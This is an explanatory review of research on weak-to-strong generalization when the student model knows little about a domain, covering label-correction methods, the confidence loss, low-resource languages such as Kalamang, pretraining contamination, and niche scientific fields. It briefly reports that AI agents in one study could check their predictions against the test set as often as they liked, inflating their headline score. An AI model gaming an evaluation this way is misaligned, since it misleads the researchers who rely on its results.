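A student may have learned roughly what kind of concept a task involves without having learned the concept itself. Awano and Suzuki (2026) study this case mathematically in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. In their setup, pretraining has narrowed the task's direction to a subspace of *s* dimensions, much smaller than the full space of *d* dimensions. The student has to learn the exact direction within that subspace from the weak labels.

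The number of weakly labeled examples the strong student needs grows roughly as $s^{3/2}$ and hardly depends on *d*. Scarcity can be represented here as a larger *s*, since a model that has read less about a domain has ruled out fewer possibilities. Doubling *s* would then require about 2.8 times as many examples. This effect is much gentler than the threshold in Yao and colleagues' model, although the guarantee also requires a more accurate supervisor as *s* grows.

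In a simulation with *d* = 1,024 and *s* = 128, many of the student's neurons reached a correlation of about 0.95 with the right direction within 10,000 steps. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct labels, with inputs from the whole space, had not reached that correlation after 20 million steps.

That comparison depends heavily on the inputs. The student generates its own training examples, nearly all of them from the relevant subspace, and the supervisor labels them. A model that knows little Kalamang might not be able to write useful Kalamang sentences for a supervisor to label. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the student will be more accurate than the supervisor on the target task, because the supervisor's error limits the student's accuracy. Awano and Suzuki count the student as stronger because it learns the task while keeping other abilities the supervisor never had. The result supports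 the idea that weak labels can elicit partial knowledge, but it provides little evidence about PGR. All of their evidence comes from theory and synthetic data.

### Too little pretraining or too few labels?

Some research instead uses "data-scarce" to mean having few weakly labeled examples for fine-tuning. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies a student with random starting parameters and no pretraining. This student has no pretrained knowledge to elicit, but it can still outperform its supervisor.

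Their explanation distinguishes easy clues from hard ones. A supervisor might recognise a dog by its face but not by its tail. It would label photographs correctly when they show the face and guess when they show only the tail. Many photographs show both. The supervisor labels these correctly because of the face, and a more capable student can use them to learn to recognise dogs by their tails as well.

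This works only with enough labels. In a simulation with a supervisor that scored 85.1%, a student with 75 weakly labeled examples did about as well as the supervisor, and one with 2,000 did better. With 20,000, the student was almost perfect early in training but got worse as it went on to fit the supervisor's errors. Oh and colleagues found a similar rise and fall on modified images of handwritten digits. The student trailed its supervisor by 1.4 points with 500 examples, led by 2.4 with 1,000, and led by only 0.7 with 2,500. (Accuracy varied by several points between runs, so the exact sizes of these gains are uncertain.)

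Scarce pretraining data and scarce labels are separate problems, but they tend to occur together. A language with few speakers has little text for pretraining and few people who can write or check labels. If an experimenter used 300 examples for Kalamang and 10,000 for French, a lower PGR on Kalamang could come from either shortage.

A student can outperform its supervisor even with no pretraining and no extra capacity. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove this for linear regression, with a student and supervisor of the same kind, trained in the same way. The student does better when the number of weak labels falls in an intermediate range. With too few labels it learns too little, and with too many it copies the supervisor's noise. In between, it copies the supervisor imperfectly and can lose more noise than signal.

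Zeinalpour and Najafi regard this smoothing as complementary to the benefit of pretraining, and both effects may occur in the same experiment. If smoothing added 2 points to a student's score, it would account for a fifth of the 10-point lead in the familiar domain above, but for the whole lead in the scarce domain.

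## What happens in experiments where the student knows little?

Many attempts to improve on plain weak-to-strong training use the student's predictions to correct its supervisor's labels. These methods tend to work when the student knows the subject. When it doesn't, they tend to fail, and training on the uncorrected labels may be better.

The evidence for this is indirect. An ideal experiment would vary how much the student had read about a domain while keeping the task, the supervisor and the student's other abilities the same. None of the studies discussed here does this. Most compare different tasks or models of different sizes, and the snapshot experiments by Yao and colleagues varied the total amount of pretraining.

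### Correcting labels with the student's opinion

The AI agents in Anthropic's study, whose best method reached a PGR of 0.97 on chat preferences, found several methods of this kind. Wen and colleagues describe one that reached 0.78:

1. Before any fine-tuning, ask the student which of two chatbot answers is better. Use several prompts, and present the answers in both orders. The strength of the student's preference gives a prior probability for each answer.
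2. Estimate how often the supervisor is wrong on examples like this one, using features such as its confidence and whether the student agrees with it.
3. Combine the two with Bayes' rule to get a corrected label.
4. Fine-tune the student on the corrected labels. Then use its new predictions to correct the labels again, and repeat.

If *y* is the answer that people really prefer, the third step is

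$$P(y \mid \text{weak label}) \;\propto\; P(\text{weak label} \mid y)\times P_{\text{student}}(y)$$

Suppose the supervisor picks answer A and is right 60% of the time, which gives odds of 1.5 to 1 for A. If the student gives B a 90% chance, or odds of 9 to 1, the combined odds are 6 to 1 for B, and the label changes. At only 55%, the combined odds still favour A, and the label stays the same. A student that gave both answers equal chances would never change a label, so the method would be the same as ordinary training.

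Something like this happened when Wen and colleagues tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4, using real training data on which answers people found more helpful. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The base model (the version with only pretraining) had preferences too weak to correct the labels much. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit what the model knew, and that the method has no fundamental flaw. They had only asked the model to choose A or B in a single token, without letting it reason first. (Anthropic's summary says this trial used the agents' most effective method, but the full report identifies it as the one above.)

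Wen and colleagues also tested two of the agents' methods on mathematics and programming tasks that the agents had not used when developing those methods. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The other relies heavily on the student's zero-shot predictions, which were much weaker on code. It recovered 0.75 of the gap on mathematics but made performance worse on code.

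This comparison supports the idea that such methods need a knowledgeable student, but it isn't evidence about scarcity. Code is one of the most common kinds of text in pretraining data, so the 4-billion-parameter student probably struggled because judging whether a program is correct is hard. The 0.97 is also inflated, because the agents could check their predictions against the test set as often as they liked. The results on mathematics and code are a better guide to how well the methods work elsewhere.

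### Does a poor zero-shot score mean the model knows little?

A model can know much more than its zero-shot answers suggest. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama models on labels the models had generated themselves, without a supervisor. Even with a carefully tuned prompt, the models' zero-shot accuracy was often no better than guessing on three common benchmarks. After fine-tuning, accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, was 90.9%, compared with 92.0% after training on correct labels. Accuracy at checking solutions to school mathematics problems was 77.0%, compared with 78.1% after training on correct labels.

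The method searches for a set of labels that the model finds coherent. It scores a labeled dataset *D* by

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labeled examples}) \;-\; I(D)$$

The sum is high when the model can predict each label $y_i$ from the rest, which it can do if the labels all reflect one concept it has learned. *I*(*D*) counts contradictions, such as A being labeled better than B and B being labeled better than A. The constant α sets the weight of the sum relative to *I*(*D*). The search starts from a few random labels, typically eight. It then adds or revises one label at a time, keeping every change that raises the score and occasionally one that lowers it.

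The researchers also designed a task on which they expected this method to fail. They imagined a person who loves poems about the sun, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun. They always counted that poem as the better one, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. The method did no better than chance.

Llama certainly had a concept of the sun and could have detected the word, but the concept wasn't salient for this task because the sun has no obvious connection to quality. A weak supervisor could probably have solved the problem, since a few hundred labels with 60% accuracy can be enough to identify such a simple rule.

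Teaching some Kalamang to a student that has read almost none takes far more information than pointing a student to a concept it already has. The sun-poem test shows what happens when a student has the knowledge but lacks the salience, and in a scarce domain the student may lack both.

### The confidence loss

Burns and colleagues raised PGR to nearly 80% on language tasks by adding a training term they call a confidence loss. Without it, the median PGR for the smallest supervisor and the largest student was about 25%. The confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students and sometimes did harm when the student and supervisor were close in size.

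Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, write the loss for a yes/no question as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{conf}} = \text{CE}\big(f(x),\ (1-\alpha)\,f_w(x) + \alpha\,\hat{f}_t(x)\big)$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the student's probability of "yes" and $f_w(x)$ is the supervisor's. The term $\hat{f}_t(x)$ is the student's probability rounded to 1 if it is above a threshold *t* and to 0 otherwise. CE is cross-entropy, the usual measure of how far a prediction is from its target, and α is usually 0.5.

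Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a 30% chance and the student gives it 90%. With a threshold of 0.5, the student's answer rounds to 1 and the target is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65. Training pulls the student towards that target, which is still a "yes", whereas ordinary training would pull it towards 30%. But the target would also be 0.65 if the student had given "yes" only a 51% chance, because rounding treats a guess like a confident answer. Training would then make the guess more confident.

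When the student and supervisor disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is right, so always siding with the student improves the labels only if the student is more accurate overall. In a scarce domain, the student might score 52% before fine-tuning while the supervisor, which has learned from correct labels, scores 55%. Siding with the student would then make the labels worse, at least early in training.

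#### Evidence from low-resource languages

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, tested another way of leaning on what a model already believes. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the next token in the training example. (A token is a word or part of a word.) The alternative minimises −*p*. The difference shows up in how strongly each token pulls on the model:

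$$\text{ordinary: } 1-p \qquad\qquad \text{alternative: } p\,(1-p)$$

If the model gives a token a 1% chance, its pull is 0.99 in ordinary training but only about 0.01 in the alternative. Tokens that the model rates as unlikely therefore have almost no effect on training under the alternative. This is useful if the model is right and the example is wrong, but it prevents learning if the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

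On mathematics, where pretraining gives models a great deal of knowledge, the alternative did much better than ordinary training, averaging 36.5% against 22.7% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Li and colleagues found the opposite in seven low-resource languages (Marathi, Telugu, Nepali, Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu). They fine-tuned a Llama model and a Qwen model on 95,000 instruction-response examples, then gave them a difficult multiple-choice exam in each language. Ordinary training scored higher in all 14 comparisons, though by only 0.2 points for Qwen in Wolof. It averaged 16.1% against the alternative's 11.5% for Llama, and 16.2% against 13.3% for Qwen. The alternative was still better than no fine-tuning in 12 of the 14 cases.

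These languages differ from mathematics in many ways besides exposure. Some have tens of millions of speakers, and Li and colleagues judged exposure partly from the models' low scores. Before fine-tuning, the models averaged 7–8% on an exam where guessing should give roughly 10%, probably because they were failing to answer in the expected format. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning the format.

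Li and colleagues also varied model size while keeping the domain fixed, which removes differences between domains. On general chat data, judges preferred the model trained with the alternative objective in 41% of comparisons at 3 billion parameters, about half at 7 billion and 57% at 14 billion. But a larger model is better at nearly everything, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowing one subject either.

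These results are hard to apply to weak-to-strong training mainly because the language experiments used correct labels. When labels are wrong, relying on the model's beliefs has an obvious advantage. Li and colleagues tested this on OpenBookQA, a set of science and common-sense questions on which Qwen2.5-14B already scored 82% before fine-tuning. The table compares the OpenBookQA results with Llama's average in the seven languages.

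| Task | Correct labels | Some labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (familiar) | Ordinary 95.0%, alternative 93.4% | Ordinary 27.0%, alternative 91.6% |
| Seven low-resource languages | Ordinary 16.1%, alternative 11.5% | Not tested |

The fall to 27.0% is surprisingly large, given that Li and colleagues describe the noise as small. Even so, the result shows that the best objective depends on label quality as well as the model's knowledge.

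A weak-to-strong experiment in a scarce domain belongs in the empty cell, where the student knows little and many labels are wrong. Li and colleagues show mathematically that ordinary training has an early advantage there too. It initially reduces error faster for a model that assigns every token equal probability, unless almost all the labels are wrong. But this result covers only the start of training, and a supervisor's systematic errors could do more damage later.

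The confidence loss would probably backfire if a student knew very little, but this is an inference from a different objective. The confidence loss mixes the student's answer into the label, while Li and colleagues' alternative reduces the influence of labels to which the student assigns low probability.

In an experiment by Lang and colleagues, the confidence loss hurt a student trained on weak labels, although the domain was familiar. GPT-2 supervised Qwen-14B on BoolQ, which asks yes/no questions about short passages. The supervisor scored 64.9%, and the student scored 65.9% with ordinary training, a PGR of about 4%. With the confidence loss, the student scored 62.2%, below its supervisor, for a PGR of about −11%. The student could reach 89.9% with correct labels, so it had plenty of ability. On the SciQ science questions, the same loss raised PGR from 46% to 61%.

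### Can a student tell what it knows?

A more careful method would use the student's own answers only on questions it can answer. Lang and colleagues had the student answer school science questions from the ARC dataset, then trained a classifier to predict which answers were right. During weak-to-strong training, the student learns from its own answer if the classifier's estimated probability that it knows the answer is above 0.8. Otherwise it learns from the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

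On BoolQ with GPT-2 as supervisor, this method reached a PGR of 15%, compared with 4% for ordinary training. In principle it suits data-scarce domains well, because a student that could detect gaps in its own knowledge would rely on the weak labels instead.

The classifier has to recognise the student's ignorance in a domain it wasn't trained on, which can be difficult. Lang and colleagues measured how often a classifier ranked a question the student got right above one the student got wrong, where chance is 50%. A classifier trained on ARC scored 89% on SciQ, which is also about science, and 80% on CosmosQA, a reading test. It scored 48% on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems that the student found much harder. A classifier trained on GSM8K itself scored 69%, so the ARC classifier had missed some signal. An experimenter could likewise train the classifier on correct labels from the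 scarce domain, but that would give the student the good supervision the experiment is supposed to withhold.

Choosing between labels also accounts for only part of the headline improvement. With a stronger supervisor, PGR on BoolQ was 18% for ordinary training and 41% for the full method. But Lang and colleagues already reached 33% when they trained the student and classifier together without using the classifier to choose labels. About two thirds of the improvement therefore didn't depend on choosing labels, and may have come from the extra training on correctly marked ARC questions.

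### What can the supervisor teach?

If the student knows little, some of the improvement may have to come from the supervisor's knowledge. The supervisor has learned from correct labels, so it may have picked up facts or rules the student lacks. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, call this complementary knowledge.

They measured how similar two models are by how much more often their answers agree than their accuracies would predict:

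$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

Two unrelated models that are each right on 80% of yes/no questions should agree on 68% of them, because both are right on 64% and both wrong on 4%. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is 0.5. (Goel and colleagues' version also takes into account the probabilities that the models give to each answer.)

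In weak-to-strong training on 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, the student's accuracy rose more when it and the supervisor were less similar. The correlation between similarity and accuracy gain was −0.85, but much of this was because dissimilar pairs also tended to differ in accuracy. After controlling for that difference, the correlation was −0.35.

To separate complementary knowledge from elicitation, Goel and colleagues looked at questions that either the supervisor or a copy of the student trained on correct labels got right, but not both. The student trained on the supervisor's weak labels correctly answered 71.9% of the questions that only the copy got right, which they attribute to elicitation. It also correctly answered 42.2% of those that only the supervisor got right, which they attribute to knowledge passed on by the supervisor. Some of that 42.2% may be luck, because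 two training runs of the same model often give different answers to questions it finds difficult.

This result also affects how to interpret the strong ceiling. On average, the ceiling model was 11.2 points more accurate than the student before training, and a model that correctly answered every question that either the ceiling model or the supervisor got right would have been 14.1 points more accurate. In a scarce domain, where the student starts out knowing less, the supervisor's contribution could matter more, and a PGR above 1 would be possible in principle.

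But Goel and colleagues studied only familiar tasks, and a low similarity score means something different if neither model knows the domain. Two models that answer at random have nothing to teach each other, even though their κ of about 0 looks promising.

### A poor writer can judge a good one

A weak supervisor doesn't always need the skill it is supervising. Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write helpful answers in Norwegian, using a judge that wrote poor Norwegian (*Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*). The student was NorMistral 11B, a version of the multilingual model Mistral Nemo with extra pretraining on Norwegian text, and the judge was the standard chat version of Mistral Nemo.

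The student first learned the format of a conversation from 1,000 English examples. It then wrote eight Norwegian answers to each prompt, the judge scored them, and reinforcement learning made the higher-scoring ones more likely. For comparison, Samuel and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on answers that another model had translated from English.

Five native speakers compared the models' answers to 100 prompts for fluency. The student trained by the judge won roughly half of its comparisons with the student trained on translations, tied about a third and lost about a sixth, for a score of 67.5% with ties counted as half a win. It scored 91.8% against its own judge.

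The choice of judge hardly affected the students' fluency. Samuel and colleagues repeated the training with eight judges, whose own fluency ranged from 39 to 84 on an automatic scale of 0 to 100. The students all scored between 92 and 94, and their scores barely correlated with their judges' scores.

The student's fluency came from pretraining on native Norwegian text, even though the result looks like a case of a student surpassing its supervisor. The judge scored qualities such as correctness and safety, and nothing in the training pushed the student to copy the judge's Norwegian. Training on translations, by contrast, pushed the student towards slightly unnatural Norwegian, and its fluency fell.

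The judges weren't weak in every respect either. All eight scored at least 86% on a test of Norwegian reading comprehension, and in the main experiment the judge could also see a good answer in English. Only chatbot conversations were scarce in Norwegian. There was plenty of ordinary text for the student to learn the language from, which isn't true of Kalamang.

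## How well do low-resource languages serve?

Low-resource languages are the most convenient data-scarce domain, since there are thousands of them and almost any text task can be translated into one. But translating a task doesn't always make it new to the model. To answer a question in Quechua about whether whales are mammals, a model has to understand some Quechua, but it can have learned the fact from English text.

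The label "low-resource" covers languages with very little in common. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) examined 150 papers and found no agreed definition. Some papers counted speakers, while others looked at text, software tools, trained linguists or money. Languages often rank differently on these measures. Quechua is called low-resource even though millions of people speak it. Cherokee has only about 2,000 speakers but better digital support than Kalaallisut, the official language of Greenland, which has about 50,000.

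A language can serve as a holdout only if the pretraining data contains little text in it, but researchers often call a language low-resource because it lacks labeled data. That was the most common data shortage in the survey, at 39.8%, compared with 6.9% for lack of text online. A language with almost no labeled data can still have plenty of web pages.

Kalamang is close to the other extreme. According to Ruder's *True Zero-shot MT*, it has fewer than 200 speakers and is essentially absent from pretraining corpora. More than half of the world's languages have both a dictionary and a grammar, according to Aycock and colleagues, but thousands have no more material than Kalamang.

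### How exposure slips in

Even a corpus that developers have filtered to keep only English usually contains other languages. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, ran a language classifier over six "English" corpora and estimated that each held between 300,000 and 406 million non-English tokens. Non-English tokens made up only 0.78% of the training data for the model RoBERTa and 0.22% for T5.

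Blevins and Zettlemoyer then tested the models on labeling words as nouns, verbs and so on in more than 50 languages. RoBERTa did better in languages it had seen more of, with a correlation of about 0.6 to 0.7. Similarity to English was a weaker predictor. The correlation with exposure was weaker for BERT and T5, partly because they couldn't represent some non-Latin characters. Blevins and Zettlemoyer didn't retrain any models on cleaner text, so they couldn't show that the stray non-English text caused the ability.

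In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) studied incidental bilingualism, meaning text in two languages that ends up in a corpus unintentionally. The training data for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, contained more than 30 million sentences paired with translations, covering all 44 languages they checked. Even the rarest of these languages had thousands of pairs, roughly as many as exist for Kalamang in total. Their low-resource group included Hindi and Bengali, which have hundreds of millions of speakers.

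They trained smaller models with and without the passages that contained translations, which made up about 0.5% of the training examples. The table shows how well the models translated French, German, Italian and Spanish into English. The scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model size | Worked examples in the prompt | With translations | Without translations |
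|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | None | 12.5 | 5.1 |
| 1 billion parameters | Five | 14.8 | 8.9 |
| 8 billion parameters | None | 24.0 | 22.2 |
| 8 billion parameters | Five | 30.4 | 27.4 |

Removing nearly all non-English text lowered the small model's score much more than the large one's. An 8-billion-parameter model still scored 17.3 without worked examples, although only in languages written in the Latin alphabet. The researchers suggest that larger models can make better use of the little text that filters miss and of similarities between languages. In a weak-to-strong experiment, a domain could therefore be a good holdout for the supervisor but a much worse one for the student.

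PaLM's poor results were also partly due to prompting. When translating out of English, it often answered in the wrong language. Writing each language's name in that language ("Français" instead of "French") raised scores by an average of 14 points on chrF, which measures overlap in short strings of characters. With five worked examples in the prompt, the choice of names made no difference.

More recent experiments confirm that a small amount of translated text can have a large effect. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained 1.35-billion-parameter models on English plus French, German or Spanish. Removing every document that mixed languages, about 2% of the corpus, cut the average translation score from 22.3 to 9.8 BLEU. Restoring only the documents that contained translations, about 0.3% of the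 corpus, raised it to 20.2, while restoring those that switched between languages without translating raised it to 12.4.

Removing the translations hardly affected reasoning and comprehension. Scores on most such tests stayed within a point or two, though on one test of answering questions across languages they fell from 30.4 to 27.5. Removing all translations would therefore create a reasonable holdout for translation but a poor one for reading comprehension. The models were small and the languages were major European ones, so the result may not hold for large models or rare languages.

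The timing of exposure matters too. *Just Go Parallel* (2025) found that a model given all its deliberately added translations at the start of training later completely lost the ability to translate. The amount of text a model was trained on is therefore an imperfect guide to how much it retains. Developers also can't easily avoid the problem by leaving translations out. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) describes a nine-language model whose training data contained small amounts of translated text even though none was added deliberately.

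### How little text does grammar need?

A model can start to apply one language's grammar to a second language after seeing very little of the second. Arnett, Chang and colleagues trained a small model on Dutch, then on a mix of Dutch and English (*Crosslingual Structural Priming and the Pre-Training Dynamics of Bilingual Language Models*, 2023). They tested it with structural priming, the tendency to reuse a sentence structure that has just appeared. After a Dutch sentence built like "the chef gives a hat to the swimmer", a model that shares grammar between the languages should assign a higher probability to the same structure in English than to "the chef gives the swimmer a hat".

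The effect became statistically significant after 983,040 English tokens, about one millionth of a trillion-token corpus. The true amount may have been larger, because the researchers suspected that the Dutch data already contained some English.

The same team repeated the test with 16 models and four language pairs. *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models* (2025) reports stable priming between English and Dutch from about 4.9 million tokens of the second language. The effects were less robust for Polish and Greek, which resemble English less than Dutch does. All of these languages are Indo-European, so a Papuan language such as Kalamang could need far more text. The Kalamang grammar book has only about 100,000 words, most of them English.

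Some transfer also seems to need no contamination at all. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares models trained separately on single languages and finds that their internal representations line up. An audit of the training data put stray English at roughly 1 MB of text at most in the largest corpora, less than the smallest corpus in which the researchers measured alignment. This revises Blevins and Zettlemoyer's account, because contamination that small could not explain the result. (The low-resource corpora were less clean, with up to 1.54% of lines in English for Swahili.)

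One plausible reason is that people use different languages to describe the same world. If so, perfectly filtering out a language would remove its words but leave some of the structure that a model could use to learn them.

### The Kalamang test

The best-known test of translation in a nearly unseen language is *Machine Translation from One Book*, by Tanzer and colleagues. The model gets reference material on Kalamang in its prompt and has to translate short sentences to or from English, with no change to its parameters. *Cartridges* (2025) describes the material as a grammar book, a bilingual word list and 375 pairs of translated sentences. The original test had just 50 sentences in each direction.

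The human baseline was a linguist who didn't know Kalamang and learned it from the same book. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025) reports that the linguist scored 57.0 chrF on translation into Kalamang, while a model in the original study scored 45.8. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro later scored 59.1. *Natural Language Processing RELIES on Linguistics* (Opitz, Wein and Schneider, 2025) still described the largest models as falling well short of the linguist, which was true in the original study but not for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

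That narrow win isn't strong evidence that the model learned Kalamang as well as a person could. Aycock and colleagues point out that the linguist may have learned from the test sentences while translating them. In the Gemini evaluation, the person who provided the human baseline was not fluent in Kalamang and rated both the model's translations and their own.

Meta's *Llama 4* page gives newer scores for two models, Maverick and the smaller Scout. With half the book in the prompt, Maverick scored 54.0 translating into Kalamang and 46.4 into English, while Scout scored 42.2 and 36.6. With the whole book, Maverick's score into Kalamang fell to 50.8, so more reference material isn't always better. Current models are well ahead of these two and would probably score higher.

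The gap between Maverick and Scout is encouraging for weak-to-strong research because it suggests that a stronger model can keep an advantage by making better use of the same material, even when both models had little pretraining data in the language. But both models had the book in context, which a weakly supervised student normally would not.

#### Examples or explanations?

Aycock and colleagues tested whether models learn Kalamang from a book much as a linguist would, as the test's title suggests. They split the book into its translated examples and its explanations of grammar, and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model than Pro. They then repeated the experiment with Nepali and Guarani. The table shows scores on chrF++, a version of chrF that also accounts for word order.

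| Material in the prompt | Into Kalamang | From Kalamang | Into Guarani | From Guarani | Into Nepali | From Nepali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 | 26.6 | 41.3 | 42.5 | 65.2 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 | 22.2 | 38.7 | 42.6 | 64.4 |
| Translated examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 | 25.8 | 41.8 | 42.5 | 64.9 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 | 19.3 | 34.5 | 41.8 | 64.5 |

For Kalamang, the examples account for most or all of the improvement, though they make up less than a fifth of the book. When translating into Kalamang, the whole book gave a score 3.6 points higher than the examples alone. Aycock and colleagues attribute this to vocabulary, because the explanations also contain some words that appear in the test. Across all their prompts, the share of test words in a prompt predicted the score well.

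A 1.3-billion-parameter translation model fine-tuned on the book's examples scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini given the whole book. The fine-tuning took about an hour on one graphics processor. Much of what looked like learning a language from a textbook was therefore closer to ordinary learning from examples.

*Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues, 2026) reviews the literature and finds that other results mostly support this. For Manchu, dictionaries helped and grammar explanations made no noticeable difference. But another group found that models could learn something about invented languages from descriptions of their grammar. Grammar explanations may help in simple cases, or when training has taught a model to use them.

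#### Is Kalamang still a holdout?

The first row of the table is the most relevant to residual exposure. Without any material, Gemini scored 11.0 and 12.7 for Kalamang, well below the 18 or 19 that Aycock and colleagues got by looking up each word in a dictionary. The book and dictionary were already online, but the model apparently retained little of them. Nepali and Guarani are different. The model could already translate both, so the book was of little use and sometimes made the translations worse. (The Kalamang test uses different sentences, so only large differences between languages mean much.)

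The Kalamang test's popularity may gradually make it less reliable. *SIEVE* (2026), a paper on teaching models from written material, doesn't print any Kalamang examples, to avoid leaking the benchmark into training data. Not every paper is as careful, and each new web crawl could pick up more copies of the test.

One way to test models on text they weren't trained on is to use a book that has never been online. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* uses a 373-page grammar from 1981 of Kanuri, a language of Nigeria and neighbouring countries. No digital version existed, so the researchers scanned the book and corrected the text by hand. They could then be sure that the models hadn't been trained on it, although other Kanuri text might have been in the training data.

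### What is scarce and what transfers?

The Kalamang sentence *Bal se sorat na*, from the grammar, means that the dog ate the fish. Its parts are roughly "dog", "already", "fish" and "eat", and the ending *-at* marks the fish as the object. The verb comes last, as it does in Japanese and Turkish, so a model that has read a lot of Japanese has seen this word order before, but it could not have learned from Japanese that *sor* means fish.

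*A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026) found that unfamiliar words were the main problem for its best Kalamang model, which repeated prominent words or inserted unrelated content in response. In Tuatschin, a Romansh dialect of Switzerland, a model translated *zarcladur*, the word for June, as "weeder". The word comes from the verb "to weed", so the model analysed its parts correctly but missed its usual meaning. Idioms and names for local customs probably cause the same difficulty, because their meanings depend on facts that perhaps only the speakers have recorded.

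Shao and colleagues found a similar division inside their models. They measured how often a sentence's or word's closest match in the other language was its translation. Without bilingual documents, the rate at the middle layer fell only from 93.7% to 92.5% for sentences, but from 68.7% to 55.1% for words. The affected models tended to translate the gist but lose detail, for example by turning "kids" into the German word for "family".

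The skill of using reference material can also transfer between languages. Šnajdr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter model to translate low-resource languages with dictionary entries, example sentences and grammar passages in the prompt. On Kalamang, which they kept out of training, its chrF score rose from 25.6 to 34.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary fine-tuning on correct translations. Across five languages absent from this training, reinforcement learning raised the average from 18 to 27, while fine-tuning lowered it to 9. A student could therefore improve in an unseen language without learning anything specific to it.

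World knowledge transfers most easily between languages, and so do memorised answers. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) notes earlier evidence that models can recall memorised English text when prompted in other languages, including lower-resource ones. Translating a familiar test into Yoruba therefore doesn't stop a model from recalling answers it memorised in English. Tests of translation ability have a related problem, because many use the same sentences in every language. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (2026) found that training on one language pair inflated scores on unseen pairs with the same target text. A model might produce the right English sentence because it was trained on that sentence, even if it wasn't trained on the rare-language version.

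The direction of translation matters for a similar reason. *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (2025) explains that a model translating into English can build a sensible sentence from a few known words, because it already writes English well. When it translates into the rare language, it has much less prior knowledge to rely on.

### Which tasks are real holdouts?

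The ratings below are judgements based on this evidence, for a language with about as much text as Kalamang.

| Task | Mainly scarce | Mainly transfers | Value as a holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering translated science questions | Words in the question | The facts and the task | Low |
| Translating into English | Words and idioms | Writing English, practice at translating | Moderate |
| Translating into the language | Words, word forms and idioms | Practice at translating | High |
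| Choosing the grammatical sentence | The language's own rules | Patterns found in other languages | High |
| Matching words to their meanings | Nearly everything | Very little | High, but with little to elicit |

Science questions and similar tests are still familiar tasks when they are written in a low-resource language. A weakly supervised student could do well on them by decoding a few words and relying on what it learned in English. A low score might only mean that it couldn't read the questions.

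Matching words to meanings is a real holdout, but the link between a word and its meaning is mostly arbitrary, so a strong model cannot work it out and would have to learn it from the weak labels.

Choosing the grammatical sentence is a better compromise, because grammar has regularities that a strong student could recognise and a weak supervisor could miss. Aycock and colleagues built such a test by pairing real Kalamang sentences with copies whose words they had partly reordered. Nobody had to label the answers, since the original sentence is assumed to be right. However, none of the researchers speaks Kalamang, so they couldn't confirm that every altered sentence was wrong. Gemini scored 99–100% on the English version. On the hardest Kalamang version, which swapped two neighbouring words, it did poorly even with reference material, which improved its accuracy by only about 7 points. The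 strong student's ceiling might therefore be too low for a useful experiment unless the altered sentences were easier to spot.

A somewhat better-documented language may offer a larger latent advantage. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) scores models on translating text into other languages and back. Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4 on African and South American low-resource languages, almost 32 points ahead of the next-best model at 43.7. Its average lead across all the language groups was about 10.5 points. This fits the earlier argument that the gap between models can be widest when only the stronger one has learned the domain. But a score of 75.4 suggests that Gemini has already learned a good deal of these languages, so choosing them for the larger gap would mean accepting more residual exposure.

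## How well do niche scientific subfields serve?

Suppose only 40 papers exist on one deep-sea worm. They record facts that appear nowhere else, such as what the worm eats and how warm its water is. But they use the same gene sequencing, control groups and significance tests as the rest of biology, and these methods appear in a vast number of other documents in a model's training data. A model could therefore identify a missing control group in an experiment on the worm even if it had no training data about worms.

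Most sciences share their mathematics, statistics and experimental logic with much larger fields, so a niche subfield's facts are usually scarce in pretraining data but its methods are not, much as Kalamang's words are scarcer than its word order. There are exceptions, such as a laboratory technique that only two groups use and have never fully written down.

### How often must a fact appear?

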